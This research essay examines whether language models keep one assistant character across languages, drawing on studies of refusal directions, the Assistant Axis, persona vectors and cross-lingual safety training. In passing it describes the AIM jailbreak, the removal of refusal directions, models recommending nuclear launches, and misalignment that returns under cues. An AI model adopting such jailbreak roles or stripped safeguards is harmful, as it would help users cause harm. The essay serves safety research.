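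An intervention by Kompella and Mahajan suggests that weaker detection of harm contributes to the gap between languages, although they conclude that the gap is not a failure to detect harm. When they added the harmfulness direction the whole time the model was writing an answer, it refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously fulfilled in the Indian languages, and only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same strength made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. Strengthening the signal of harm therefore led to refusals even though the last layers worked differently in each language.

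Separate machinery for refusing in Hindi and English does not show that a model has several characters, since a bilingual person also needs different words to say no in each language. The shared representation of harm is a better guide to character, and in Sarvam-30B it suggests one character with a weaker harm signal outside English. However, Sarvam built the model for these languages, so the model probably learned far more from Tamil or Punjabi text than their small share of the web would suggest. The result may not extend to a language like Tajik in Qwen2.5, which had much less opportunity to learn it.

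## Is the assistant character represented the same way in every language?

Sarvam-30B represents harm in much the same way in Hindi and Tamil as in English, but an assistant's character also includes honesty, tone, and the habit of answering as an assistant rather than in another role, such as a pirate or prophet. If a model has the same assistant character in every language, its activations should separate the assistant from other roles along roughly the same direction in each language.

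### Concepts shared between languages

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku works like a separate model for each language, such as a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude". Researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then put into the language of the prompt. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave synonyms in French and Chinese too.

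This sharing seems to increase with model size. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. Sharing also increases over the course of a text. In a preliminary result, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared English paragraphs with their French translations and measured what share of the features active in either version was active in both. This share was higher for the last sentences than for the first. For unrelated paragraphs it fell instead, so the model was probably building up a fuller representation of what each text meant. Tests with very short prompts may therefore exaggerate how differently a model treats two languages.

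The concepts that models share across languages are often closest to English. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Wendler and colleagues, who found that Llama models went through English when translating from French to Chinese. About 89% of Llama 2's training text was English. Models adapted to Japanese went through Japanese instead, so the intermediate language depends on the training data. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) converted activations at intermediate layers directly into words while models processed French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carry much of the meaning, the models first produced something close to the English word and only later the word in the target language.

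This evidence of shared concepts rules out a model that keeps its languages completely separate, but it doesn't settle how many characters the model has. The model could still combine the same concepts into a different assistant in each language, just as a bilingual author can use the same idea of generosity to write a generous hero in English and a miserly one in French.

### Does the language of reasoning matter?

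Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English whatever the language of the question. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the user's language in several open models, including Qwen3-32B. English reasoning generally gave more correct answers to math and science questions, and its advantage was largest in low-resource languages. But it also introduced translation mistakes, which in one model caused 77% of the wrong answers to math problems in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones.

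Instructions don't reliably change the language a model reasons in. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model told to reason in Greek failed to do so on 72% of questions. After further training on Greek reasoning, it never reasoned in English when told to. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese, also describes models falling back to English or Chinese partway through their reasoning.

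A model that reasons in English could appear to have the same character in every language, as with the Claude replies that Piper suspected of being translations. Researchers can test this by varying the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* tested nine models this way on 847 moral dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. The models judged whether the narrator was in the wrong. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

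Changing the language of the reasoning moved the share of "in the wrong" verdicts on the Reddit stories by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. The ratio was about the same on the Chinese stories. Most models became more lenient in Chinese, but their priorities stayed largely the same. The paper ranked considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness by their estimated effect on each model's verdicts, and the rankings in different language conditions had an average correlation of 0.88. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) similarly found that models' moral reasoning drew on the same broad values in each language but emphasized them differently.

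The instruction about reasoning makes this result harder to interpret. One example prompt in the paper tells the model it is "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which assigns it a role as well as a language. Asking for Chinese reasoning with English moral standards weakened the effect but did not remove it. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long, so some of the leniency could come from less deliberation. Some models, especially Chinese ones, often did not reason in English when asked to.

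A more dramatic example comes from Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, who had models advise a fictional country in a board game. The country has nuclear weapons and its opponent does not. In the main scenario, it is already winning and gains nothing from a nuclear launch except certainty. The prompt stresses winning and never mentions morality or civilians. Touchent asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its decision 30 times in each of four conditions:

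| Launches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Switching the reasoning to Japanese lowered the launch rate by 56 points with the English prompt (from 93% to 37%) and by 73 points with the Japanese prompt. Switching the prompt to Japanese lowered it by only 13 points with English reasoning and 30 points with Japanese reasoning. A flawed translation can't explain the 56-point drop, because the prompt was in English both times apart from the name of the language to reason in.

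The models never mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, so this may not reflect a Japanese character shaped by the bombings, although Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may be responsible. When the test gave no instructions about reasoning, Sonnet launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese or French ones. When its English reasoning included moral words, it launched in 1 of 13 runs, compared with 11 of 17 when it didn't. Japanese reasoning included such words more often.

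The effect also varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese than in English (13% versus 53%) but every time in French and Portuguese. Five of the nine models showed no reduction in Japanese, and four of those launched almost every time in every language. Sonnet may have been almost evenly split between launching and not launching, with the language making one line of thought more likely. A model in that position can change its decision completely without changing its values much.

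### Finding the direction of the assistant

Researchers can study the assistant character through a model's activations, without relying on its individual decisions. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used only English to extract the Assistant Axis, the direction in activation space from role-playing toward the default assistant, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

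They began with 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard. For each role they had five instructions telling the model to play it, and they combined these with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question was "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" A second model checked whether each answer really played the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers that did, and also over answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

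$$a = \mu_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\mu_r$$

Here $\mu_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, $\mu_r$ is the average when it fully plays role $r$, and $n$ is the number of roles.

A subtraction like this always produces some direction, so the researchers checked whether this one was important. They calculated the direction along which the roles differed most, without using the default answers. Fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end. In the middle layer of all three models, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis.

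Steering models along the axis changed their behavior. When the researchers pushed a model away from the assistant end, it more readily claimed to be the person it was playing, and strong pushes often made its style mystical and theatrical. Pushing a model toward the assistant end made it more resistant to jailbreaks that assign it a harmful role.

The axis already exists in models that have only been pretrained, where it is associated with helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. Part of the assistant character therefore comes from ordinary text, which differs in amount and content between languages. But the axis only measures how much a model is acting as an assistant, so a frank assistant and a flattering one could both score high on it.

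### The same measurement in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues repeated the procedure in English and 30 other languages, mainly with Qwen3-32B. They used a random sample of 30 roles and 50 questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol translated into all 30 languages at once. In English, this smaller set produced almost the same axis as the full set, with a cosine similarity of 0.964.

The other languages' axes ranged in similarity to the English one from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. These values correspond to angles of about 68, 24 and 42 degrees, respectively. Even the Swahili value is far above the near-zero similarity of two random directions.

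Sampling noise can't explain the gap either. Two separate runs in English agreed at 0.969, and two in Swahili at 0.886. If both languages had exactly the same underlying axis and each measurement added its own independent noise, the expected similarity between them would be

$$\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886} \approx 0.93$$

The measured 0.378 is far lower. Dividing it by 0.93 to correct for noise raises it only to about 0.41.

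The differences correlate with the amount of web text in each language. Across the 30 languages, a language's share of Common Crawl had a correlation of 0.774 with how similar its axis is to the English axis, and 0.904 with the length of its axis, which reflects how clearly the model separates the assistant from other roles. In Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, similarity and length also rose with the amount of web text, though less strongly in Llama.

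Yoo and colleagues also computed the direction by contrasting the assistant with five roles from the far end of the English axis instead of 30 random roles. The table shows averages for Qwen3-32B.

| | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to English, 30 random roles | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.577 |
| Similarity to English, five extreme roles | 0.918 | 0.860 | 0.713 |
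| Length of the direction, five extreme roles | 17.5 | 13.1 | 8.9 |
| Answers that fully played the assigned role | 82% | 68% | 38% |

In languages with less training data, the assistant direction is weaker and less similar to the English one. The weakness fits uneven training of a single character, while the lower similarity fits separate characters. But if the characters were separate, there would be no particular reason for the differences to track how much web text each language has.

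### Different assistants or weaker role-play?

Yoo and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-32B does not have a single assistant representation across languages. Their measurements support this if "single" means identical. But the axis they measure runs between the assistant and role-playing, so it can change across languages because the representation of the assistant changes, that of role-playing changes, or both.

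The last row of the table suggests that the role-playing changes a great deal. Other studies also find that models follow role instructions poorly outside English. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026), Llama 3 8B answered test questions in English after being told to play a role. It got 52% right when the instruction was in English and 25% when it was in Khmer, about what guessing would produce on a four-option test. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested jailbreaks that often use long role-play stories. When Llama 3.1 8B didn't refuse, its answers scored 73 for harmfulness in English and 51 in other languages, apparently because it followed the stories less competently in those languages. A limit on answer length may account for some of that gap.

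Failed role-play would shorten an axis. Suppose that only a share $q$ of the answers play the role, with average activation $R$, and that the others are ordinary answers at the default state $D$. The measured axis is then

$$D - \left[qR + (1-q)D\right] = q(D - R)$$

If $q$ is 0.4, the axis is 40% of its proper length but points in the same direction. This kind of failure could explain why the axes are shorter in low-resource languages, but not why they point in different directions. Other failures could also change the direction. For example, if the model misreads the Swahili word for "shaman" and plays a doctor, the Swahili axis contrasts the assistant with a different set of characters.

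Yoo and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only answers that a judge had rated as fully playing the role. But the judge was told that such an answer gives the model another name or doesn't mention being an AI, so a vague answer that never mentions AI might pass. When the team recalculated the axes from all the answers, the correlations with web text hardly changed. This rules out the smaller number of usable answers in low-resource languages as the cause, but weaker role-playing remains a possible cause because the recalculation included the failed answers.

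The choice of roles affects the measured similarity about as much as the choice of language. In English alone, the direction based on five extreme roles had a similarity of 0.831 to the published Assistant Axis, slightly lower than the average between English and other high-resource languages when the method stays the same. Using the extreme roles also raises the average similarity between English and low-resource languages from 0.577 to 0.713. A similarity of 0.8 between two languages is therefore weak evidence that the assistant character differs between them. The lowest values need more explanation, but a few badly translated or badly played roles could account for part of them, and no native speaker checked the translations.

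Tokenization is another partial explanation. Languages that the model splits into more tokens per character had axes less like the English one. When Yoo and colleagues considered tokens per character and the amount of web text together, both helped to predict an axis's similarity to the English one, about equally strongly, but only the amount of web text helped to predict its length. Similarity to English in basic vocabulary made no clear difference once they accounted for the amount of web text.

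To avoid the problem, Yoo and colleagues also compared the default states themselves, which involve no role-playing. In languages with less web text, the default state was less like the English one and lay further from the assistant end of the English axis (a correlation of 0.831 with web text). But the average activation of Swahili answers reflects everything that Swahili text has in common, including its grammar and tokens. Subtracting one Swahili average from another removes most of this, but the default state is a single average with nothing subtracted. It could therefore lie closer to role-playing on the English axis simply because it is in Swahili.

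The position of the default state still matters for safety tools. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues proposed activation capping, which is meant to keep a model in character by raising any activation that falls below a minimum position along the Assistant Axis. When the minimum was set from English answers, the average default state in each of the 30 other languages was below it. A minimum set this way would therefore alter many ordinary answers in Hindi or Swahili.

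### What the axes have in common

To find out what each axis encodes, Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates how a small change in an activation affects the words a model is likely to write now or later, averaged over about a thousand texts. For a given direction, it lists the words that the direction makes more likely.

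The word that best matched the assistant end of the axis was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four others. At the role-playing end, Chinese literary words such as "eternal" were common. The axes thus share a core, in which the assistant gives practical advice and the other characters speak more poetically, although the best match for Swahili, "subsidies", is only loosely connected with assistance. This pattern fits one assistant, represented with varying accuracy, better than 31 unrelated ones. The lens is too coarse to show whether the advice is equally honest or flattering in each language.

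Chinese was the exception. Although it is a high-resource language, its axis had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English axis and averaged 0.51 with the axes of the other languages, which averaged 0.79 with each other. The Chinese axis was also the longest, at 28.3 compared with 23.2 for English, so a weak signal can't explain the low similarity. By these figures, about 17.5 units of the Chinese axis lie along the English direction, which is three quarters of the English axis's length, and about 22 units lie at right angles to it.

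The several-characters reading predicts a strong axis with a large extra component. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant might be defined partly by following rules, since Qwen3 models decline to answer or answer falsely on sensitive political topics in Chinese even when they have the correct information. As support, they cite the word "adherence", which is listed at the assistant end of the Chinese axis. But it is listed beside two sexual terms, one in Spanish, so it could be there by accident. The words at the role-playing end include "really", "funny" and "guys", which would fit a contrast between formal and casual writing equally well.

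Another possibility is that the Chinese axis differs from the rest even though the assistant is the same. The other axes contain Chinese words, which suggests that when Qwen3 plays a role in German or Thai, its activations shift toward Chinese literary language. In Chinese, the default and role-played answers are both already in Chinese, so this shift could largely cancel out. If Alibaba's training instead created a distinct Chinese assistant, the Chinese axis should not stand out in Gemma and Llama, which come from American companies.

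### Does the difference affect behavior?

Yoo and colleagues used a jailbreak called AIM to test whether the different directions have different effects. AIM tells the model to play an amoral chatbot invented by Machiavelli. They combined a translation of it with 315 harmful requests in nine languages, then steered Qwen3-32B along either the English axis or the axis of the language in use.

Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Strong steering toward the assistant lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. Steering away along the language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering away along the English axis, averaged over several strengths, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000023). When steering toward the assistant, the language's own axis clearly reduced harmful help more than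 the English axis at only one strength, by 1.8 points. At high strength, both axes reduced it by similar amounts.

The 2.1 points look small next to the 28-point drop from steering toward the assistant, but less so next to the 6.6-point rise from steering away. Still, if harmful help depended only on a model's position along its own language's axis, the English axis should have been about 38% as effective in Swahili. Its strong effect across the nine languages suggests that the part the axes share accounts for most of the effect. Separate results for each language would test this better, because an average over nine can hide a large difference in Swahili if the differences in Italian and Vietnamese are small.

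Without steering, Qwen3-32B never gave clear, useful help with a harmful request in Chinese, even with the AIM instruction. Its long Chinese axis could mean the assistant is harder to push out of character in Chinese. But thorough safety training in Chinese would produce the same result, even if the assistant's values were the same in every language.

### Do personality traits transfer?

A persona vector is a direction for a single trait, such as flattery or malice. Most of the evidence is that a vector from one language also has an effect in another, which would be unlikely if each language had its own character. However, vectors don't transfer equally well in both directions. Yoo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and Kang, who found that vectors for "evil" transferred better from high-resource languages to low-resource ones than the reverse. Ivanova found a similar pattern for refusals,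 where the English direction had some effect in Bashkir but the Bashkir direction had almost none in English. A vector seems to be more useful, in any language, when it comes from a language in which the model learned the trait well.

Schut and colleagues found that steering worked better with English vectors than with vectors from the language of the text. Yoo and colleagues report the opposite for the Assistant Axis. Both results could be right, since the studies used different models and steered different things. An ordinary concept may depend mainly on the shared, English-centered space, while the assistant's way of speaking may be tied more closely to the language it is using.

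Traits can also transfer through a model's parameters. *Personality Vector* (2025) trained a model on English dialogues that expressed a personality trait and calculated how the model's parameters had changed. Adding this change to a Korean and a Chinese model shifted their personalities in the intended direction too, so the trait was more than a set of English phrases.

Successful transfer shows that languages share the means of expressing a trait, but not that the assistant has the same amount of that trait in each language. A partial difference in direction between languages might also matter for character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed the direction for "evil" during a model's training and sorted the model's answers by type, such as cruelty for pleasure and harm as a means to an end. The mix of types changed as the direction shifted, which suggests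 that different directions can correspond to different versions of a character.

Researchers could apply the same idea to languages by measuring Qwen3-32B's default answers in English, Chinese and Swahili against directions for individual traits, such as calm, generosity or flattery. If the assistant were equally generous but less distinct in Swahili, the generosity direction should separate generous answers from mean ones less clearly in that language, but the default answers should fall at the same relative point between the two. Default answers at a different relative point would suggest that the assistant has a different character in Swahili.

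## Does training in one language carry over to the others?

Researchers can test whether a model has one character across languages by training it further in one language and checking whether the assistant changes in the others. This is a more direct test than examining activations, which show how the model represents its assistant at one moment. Teaching a model to be blunter in English should make it blunter in Hindi too if it has a single character, but not if it has a separate one for each language.

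Many models could fall in between. In the earlier example of a frank and a flattering assistant, three English training examples raised the odds of frankness in English to 64 to 1. If each example only doubles the odds in Hindi, they reach 8 to 1, and Hindi users still get the flatterer about one time in nine. After ten examples, the Hindi odds exceed 1,000 to 1, and it would be almost impossible to distinguish this model from one with a single character by testing.

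### Political opinions trained in English

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* tested models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish on 239 statements from voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. Only six of the 15 models gave answers stable enough under rewording to be worth comparing. These six mostly leaned left, and their answers seldom differed by language, though they favored environmental protection more in German, Italian and Spanish than in English.

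The researchers then trained two of the six models, Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, on statements from English party manifestos. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. To push a model to the left, they marked as preferred the answers that agreed with 5,000 left-wing statements and disagreed with 5,000 right-wing ones. To push it to the right, they did the reverse. Each statement appeared twice, with the answer options in both orders, so that the model couldn't learn to choose an answer by its place in the list.

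Opinions moved by nearly the same amount in all five languages. The shift to the right was larger than the shift to the left, since the models already leaned left. Afterward, Phi showed no significant differences between languages, and Llama showed only one, on the welfare state after right-wing training. The training also affected the short opinionated summaries that the models wrote, so its effect was not limited to which option they chose.

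This is good evidence that the models don't hold separate political opinions in these five languages, but the conditions favored that result. All five are high-resource Western languages, and the models gave similar answers in them before the training. A harder test would start from a known gap, such as the one between Chinese and English answers about China's government. The study also trained models only in English, so it doesn't show whether training in another language, such as Italian, would have changed the English answers just as much.

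### Limits from pretraining and from post-training

Early experiments suggested that safety training barely helped in low-resource languages, even when the training data included those languages. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) translated safety dialogues into nine languages and trained Llama 2 7B on the originals and the translations. Five of the ten languages were high-resource, and the other five were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, leaving out irrelevant ones.

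| Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Trained to imitate approved answers | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| Then trained with a reward for preferred answers | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 |

High-resource and low-resource languages were only 3 points apart before the training and 12 to 21 points apart after it. When Shen and colleagues trained the model in one language at a time, high-resource examples helped only in high-resource languages, and low-resource examples helped in neither group.

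Shen and colleagues blame pretraining, because a model that handles Kamba poorly can't learn much from safety examples in Kamba. Even Meta's chat version gave relevant answers to only 37% of the harmful requests in the low-resource languages, compared with 91% in the others. But better training might have achieved more. The researchers' own training was weak in every language, and the reward stage undid part of the earlier improvement. The low-resource examples came from a fairly small translation model and may have contained many errors.

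A limit set in pretraining should persist whatever safety examples a model receives, while a modest amount of further training, perhaps even in another language, should remove one set in post-training. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, provide evidence on this from 12 European languages. They took versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal direction and used DPO to restore refusals, with 2,889 examples per language and several combinations of languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that still got a harmful answer, in English and on average in six Slavic and Baltic languages.

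| Training | 8B model: English | 8B model: Slavic and Baltic | 70B model: English | 70B model: Slavic and Baltic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original model | 0.6 | 18.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Refusals removed | 74.7 | 59.0 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| Restored in English only | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Restored in English and five other West European languages | 0.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| Restored in all languages but English | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
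| Restored in all 12 languages | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

After training on English examples alone, the 8B model gave far fewer harmful answers in the Slavic and Baltic languages than Meta's original did. It must therefore already have been capable enough in these languages to refuse, and the original gap came largely from post-training. The result may overstate how well the method works, because the training and test requests came from the same automated process and every preferred answer was a refusal. A model could therefore do well on this test by refusing more requests of every kind.

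English examples worked less well in the 70B model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian. The English set was the smallest, but its size doesn't fully explain this, because the model still gave harmful answers to 11.1% of Slovenian requests with the West European set, which had six times as many examples. Including Slovenian and the other missing languages reduced that to 1.5%.

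Refusals also spread to English from the other 11 languages. But when Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model in one language at a time, English gave the best results across languages, French also did well, and Latvian and Lithuanian did worst. In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) found a similar imbalance in the activations of older models. Directions for concepts such as fairness and truthfulness transferred mainly one way between high- and low-resource languages. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the uneven mix of languages in pretraining.

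### Refusals in languages left out of training

The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) groups methods for closing the safety gap between languages into three types: better data, new training objectives and direct changes to a model's internals. Methods that improve refusals in a language without using any examples in that language provide the best evidence about transfer.

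Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, use a model's English behavior to train the same model in other languages. They run two copies of the model, a "student" that receives a harmful request only in, say, Bengali, and a "teacher" that also receives it in English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The method needs the requests in both languages, but no pre-written or translated answers.

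Most tokens in a refusal matter little, so Qin and colleagues give more weight to those where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's top token a low probability. For example, if the teacher's confidence is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the student gives that token a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.81. If the student already gives it 0.9, the weight is only 0.09. The training therefore concentrates on the words that turn an answer into a refusal.

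Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, look for the layer where a model's activations group texts by meaning more than by language. At each layer, they compute one silhouette score for how well the activations separate languages and another for how well they separate requests regardless of language. They choose the layer where the second score exceeds the first by the most, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They then train a small classifier on that layer's activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When the classifier detects harm, the method inserts a written instruction to refuse in the user's language, and further training teaches the model to answer accordingly.

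Qin and colleagues trained in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, while Yang and colleagues used English, Chinese and Korean. The table shows failure rates in three languages that neither team trained in, before and after self-distillation in which the teacher wrote the practice answers.

| Method and model | Thai | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, Llama 3 8B | 10.8 → 2.2 | 69.5 → 6.0 | 39.4 → 11.1 |
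| Self-distillation, Qwen3 8B | 9.5 → 2.9 | 94.9 → 63.8 | 19.7 → 17.5 |
| Shared-layer classifier, Llama 3.1 8B | 17 → 0 | 46 → 8 | 9 → 1 |
| Shared-layer classifier, Qwen2.5 7B | 3 → 1 | 56 → 13 | 8 → 0 |

The rates are not directly comparable between the methods because Qin and colleagues also count invalid answers as failures. This explains the exception in the table, Qwen3 in Swahili. Its failure rate was still 63.8% after training, but 57.1 points of that were invalid answers and only 6.7 were unsafe ones. The trained model reasoned safely in English but couldn't write a valid answer in Swahili. That limit comes from pretraining. Llama 3 improved greatly in Swahili, which shows that its failures there came mainly from post-training.

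Yang and colleagues found that their method similarly depended on how well a model understood the language. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, their classifier recognized harmful Swahili requests better in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test in Swahili, but the improvement leveled off once a model knew the language reasonably well. The method did worse than the best ordinary safety training when they moved the classifier to Llama's last layer, where activations group mainly by language.

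These results are hard to reconcile with the weak connection to English that Oppong and colleagues found in low-resource languages, for both directly translated and culturally adapted requests. With such a weak connection, we would not expect refusals to spread to Swahili without any Swahili examples. The connection may be weak before this training but easy to strengthen, or it may lie in layers other than the one Oppong and colleagues mainly reported.

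A third method changes selected weights directly, without any training. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, first look for "safety neurons", units that respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests. High-resource languages share many of these, while low-resource languages share fewer with English or with one another. Liang and colleagues then calculate a small change to the weights of these neurons, $\Delta W$, that minimizes

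$$\|X_{\text{harm}}\,\Delta W - D\|^2 + \gamma\,\|X_{\text{safe}}\,\Delta W\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta W\|^2$$

Here $X_{\text{harm}}$ contains the neurons' inputs for harmful requests in the weaker languages, and $D$ is the difference between the neurons' response to those requests and their response to the same requests in English. The first term moves the response toward the English one. The second penalizes any effect on harmless requests, whose inputs are in $X_{\text{safe}}$, and the third keeps the change small. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of each penalty.

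In Qwen2.5 7B, the edit reduced unsafe answers in Bengali from 98 to 60 out of 313. Combining it with the method from *MPO* (2025), which trains a model to prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as in its dominant one, reduced them to 11. But in Llama 3.2 3B, unsafe answers in Hebrew rose from 39 to 46 after the edit. Liang and colleagues call their test "zero-shot" because the requests were new, but the languages may not have been. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about transfer than those for Swahili.

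### The cost in harmless requests

For all three methods, the main evidence on side effects comes from tests of knowledge and mathematics. Knowledge scores fell by at most a few points and sometimes rose, so the methods did not make the models refuse everything. But exam questions seldom sound dangerous, so a model could keep its scores while refusing harmless questions about medicines or knives.

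Self-distillation did much more damage when Qin and colleagues showed the teacher ready-made refusals instead of letting it reason from the English request. With the refusals, Llama 3's knowledge score fell from 48.2% to 18.6%. Qin and colleagues suspect the model learned a shortcut rather than how to recognize harm.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) measures unwarranted refusals directly. Its method trains the parts of a model that support safety in several languages at once. The trained models refused about as often as the original models on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and on ordinary multilingual tasks. A version of the method restricted to high-resource languages was consistently less effective at improving safety.

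Matched examples of harmful and harmless requests might also limit unwarranted refusals. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turn harmful requests into templates, translate them into 60 languages, and fill the blanks with local terms. Some of these terms are harmful and some are harmless, so a model can't tell from the template alone whether to refuse. For several models, the localized requests exposed failures that plain translation missed. Anchoring a model to its English refusals may not prevent such failures, because the harm may have no close English equivalent.

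### Unwanted traits

Undesirable changes also spread between languages. Llama 2 learned a slant from Chinese state news, and that slant appeared in its English answers too. Removing the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 70B raised its failure rate in all 12 languages that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested. In Slovenian, the rate rose from 7% to 73%.

A conversational style may carry over only partly. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) trained a model to give brief, Socratic answers that ask questions, then tested it on ten scenarios in each of seven languages. Brevity carried over well, but the model asked questions in three of the ten English scenarios and in none of the German or Portuguese ones. Chance could easily explain that difference with so few scenarios. The training text was also multilingual, so this is not a clean test of whether training in one language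 carries over to others.

Removing a bad trait from a model in one language might leave it in another. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies a related problem within a single language. Earlier research found that a model trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Later training on harmless examples can seem to fix such a model, but the bad behavior may return when a prompt contains certain cues. A language could be such a cue. If all the harmless examples were in English, the model might pass every English test and still misbehave in Hindi. Researchers could check this by training the bad behavior into a model in both languages, removing it in English and testing the model in Hindi.

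### Partial transfer

If refusals spread from English to Swahili, the model can't have wholly separate characters in the two languages, but it could still have several characters that share some parts. Training that sharpens a shared concept of harm could make every character refuse more, even if one is frank and another flatters. The political study is less open to this explanation because it changed opinions on many subjects at once, but it didn't test whether the model's manner differed between languages.

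Incomplete transfer is just as ambiguous. Qwen3's invalid Swahili answers reflect poor command of the language rather than a Swahili character with its own limits. It is harder to explain why Llama 3.1 70B, after English-only training, gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests, compared with 2.1% for the 8B model, which probably knows Slovenian less well. The larger model may have learned a rule more specific to English, which would be evidence for partly separate assistants in different languages. But Anthropic found that larger models share more of their features between languages, and the result could be unusual because it comes from a single training run.

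Researchers could test this by repeating the training with increasing numbers of English examples. If the Slovenian failure rate keeps falling, the model treats English examples as partial evidence about its Slovenian assistant, as in the 8-to-1 odds example. If the rate levels off well above the 1.5% reached when training included Slovenian examples, the model can learn something specific to Slovenian that English training doesn't teach.

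## Do different answers in two languages imply two characters?

Many bilingual people answer personality tests and moral questions differently depending on the language, yet we count each of them as one person. By the same reasoning, a model that encourages people in Hindi and challenges them in Russian could still have a single character. The comparison is useful, but language's effects on people's answers are smaller and less certain than they first seemed, and models lack some of what makes a bilingual speaker one person.

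### Bilingual people and personality tests

The psychology blog Mixing Memory (2006) quotes an early example from 1995. Bilingual Chinese managers in Hong Kong filled in a values questionnaire in either English or Chinese. Those who used English answered more like American managers.

Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and colleagues (2006), in *Do bilinguals have two personalities?*, looked for a similar effect in personality. They first compared Americans who spoke only English with Mexicans who spoke only Spanish, to learn which differences to expect. Then they tested three groups of Spanish–English bilinguals in the two countries, 225 people in all according to Scientific American. In each language, participants had an interview and then completed a Big Five questionnaire. They rated themselves more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English, traits on which the monolingual Americans had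 also scored higher than the Mexicans. Ramírez-Esparza described the changes as modest. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researchers ruled out translation as the cause.

Their explanation is "cultural frame switching". Someone who has absorbed two cultures interprets the world through one or the other, depending on which one a cue such as language brings to mind. This resembles a mild form of the view that a model has several characters.

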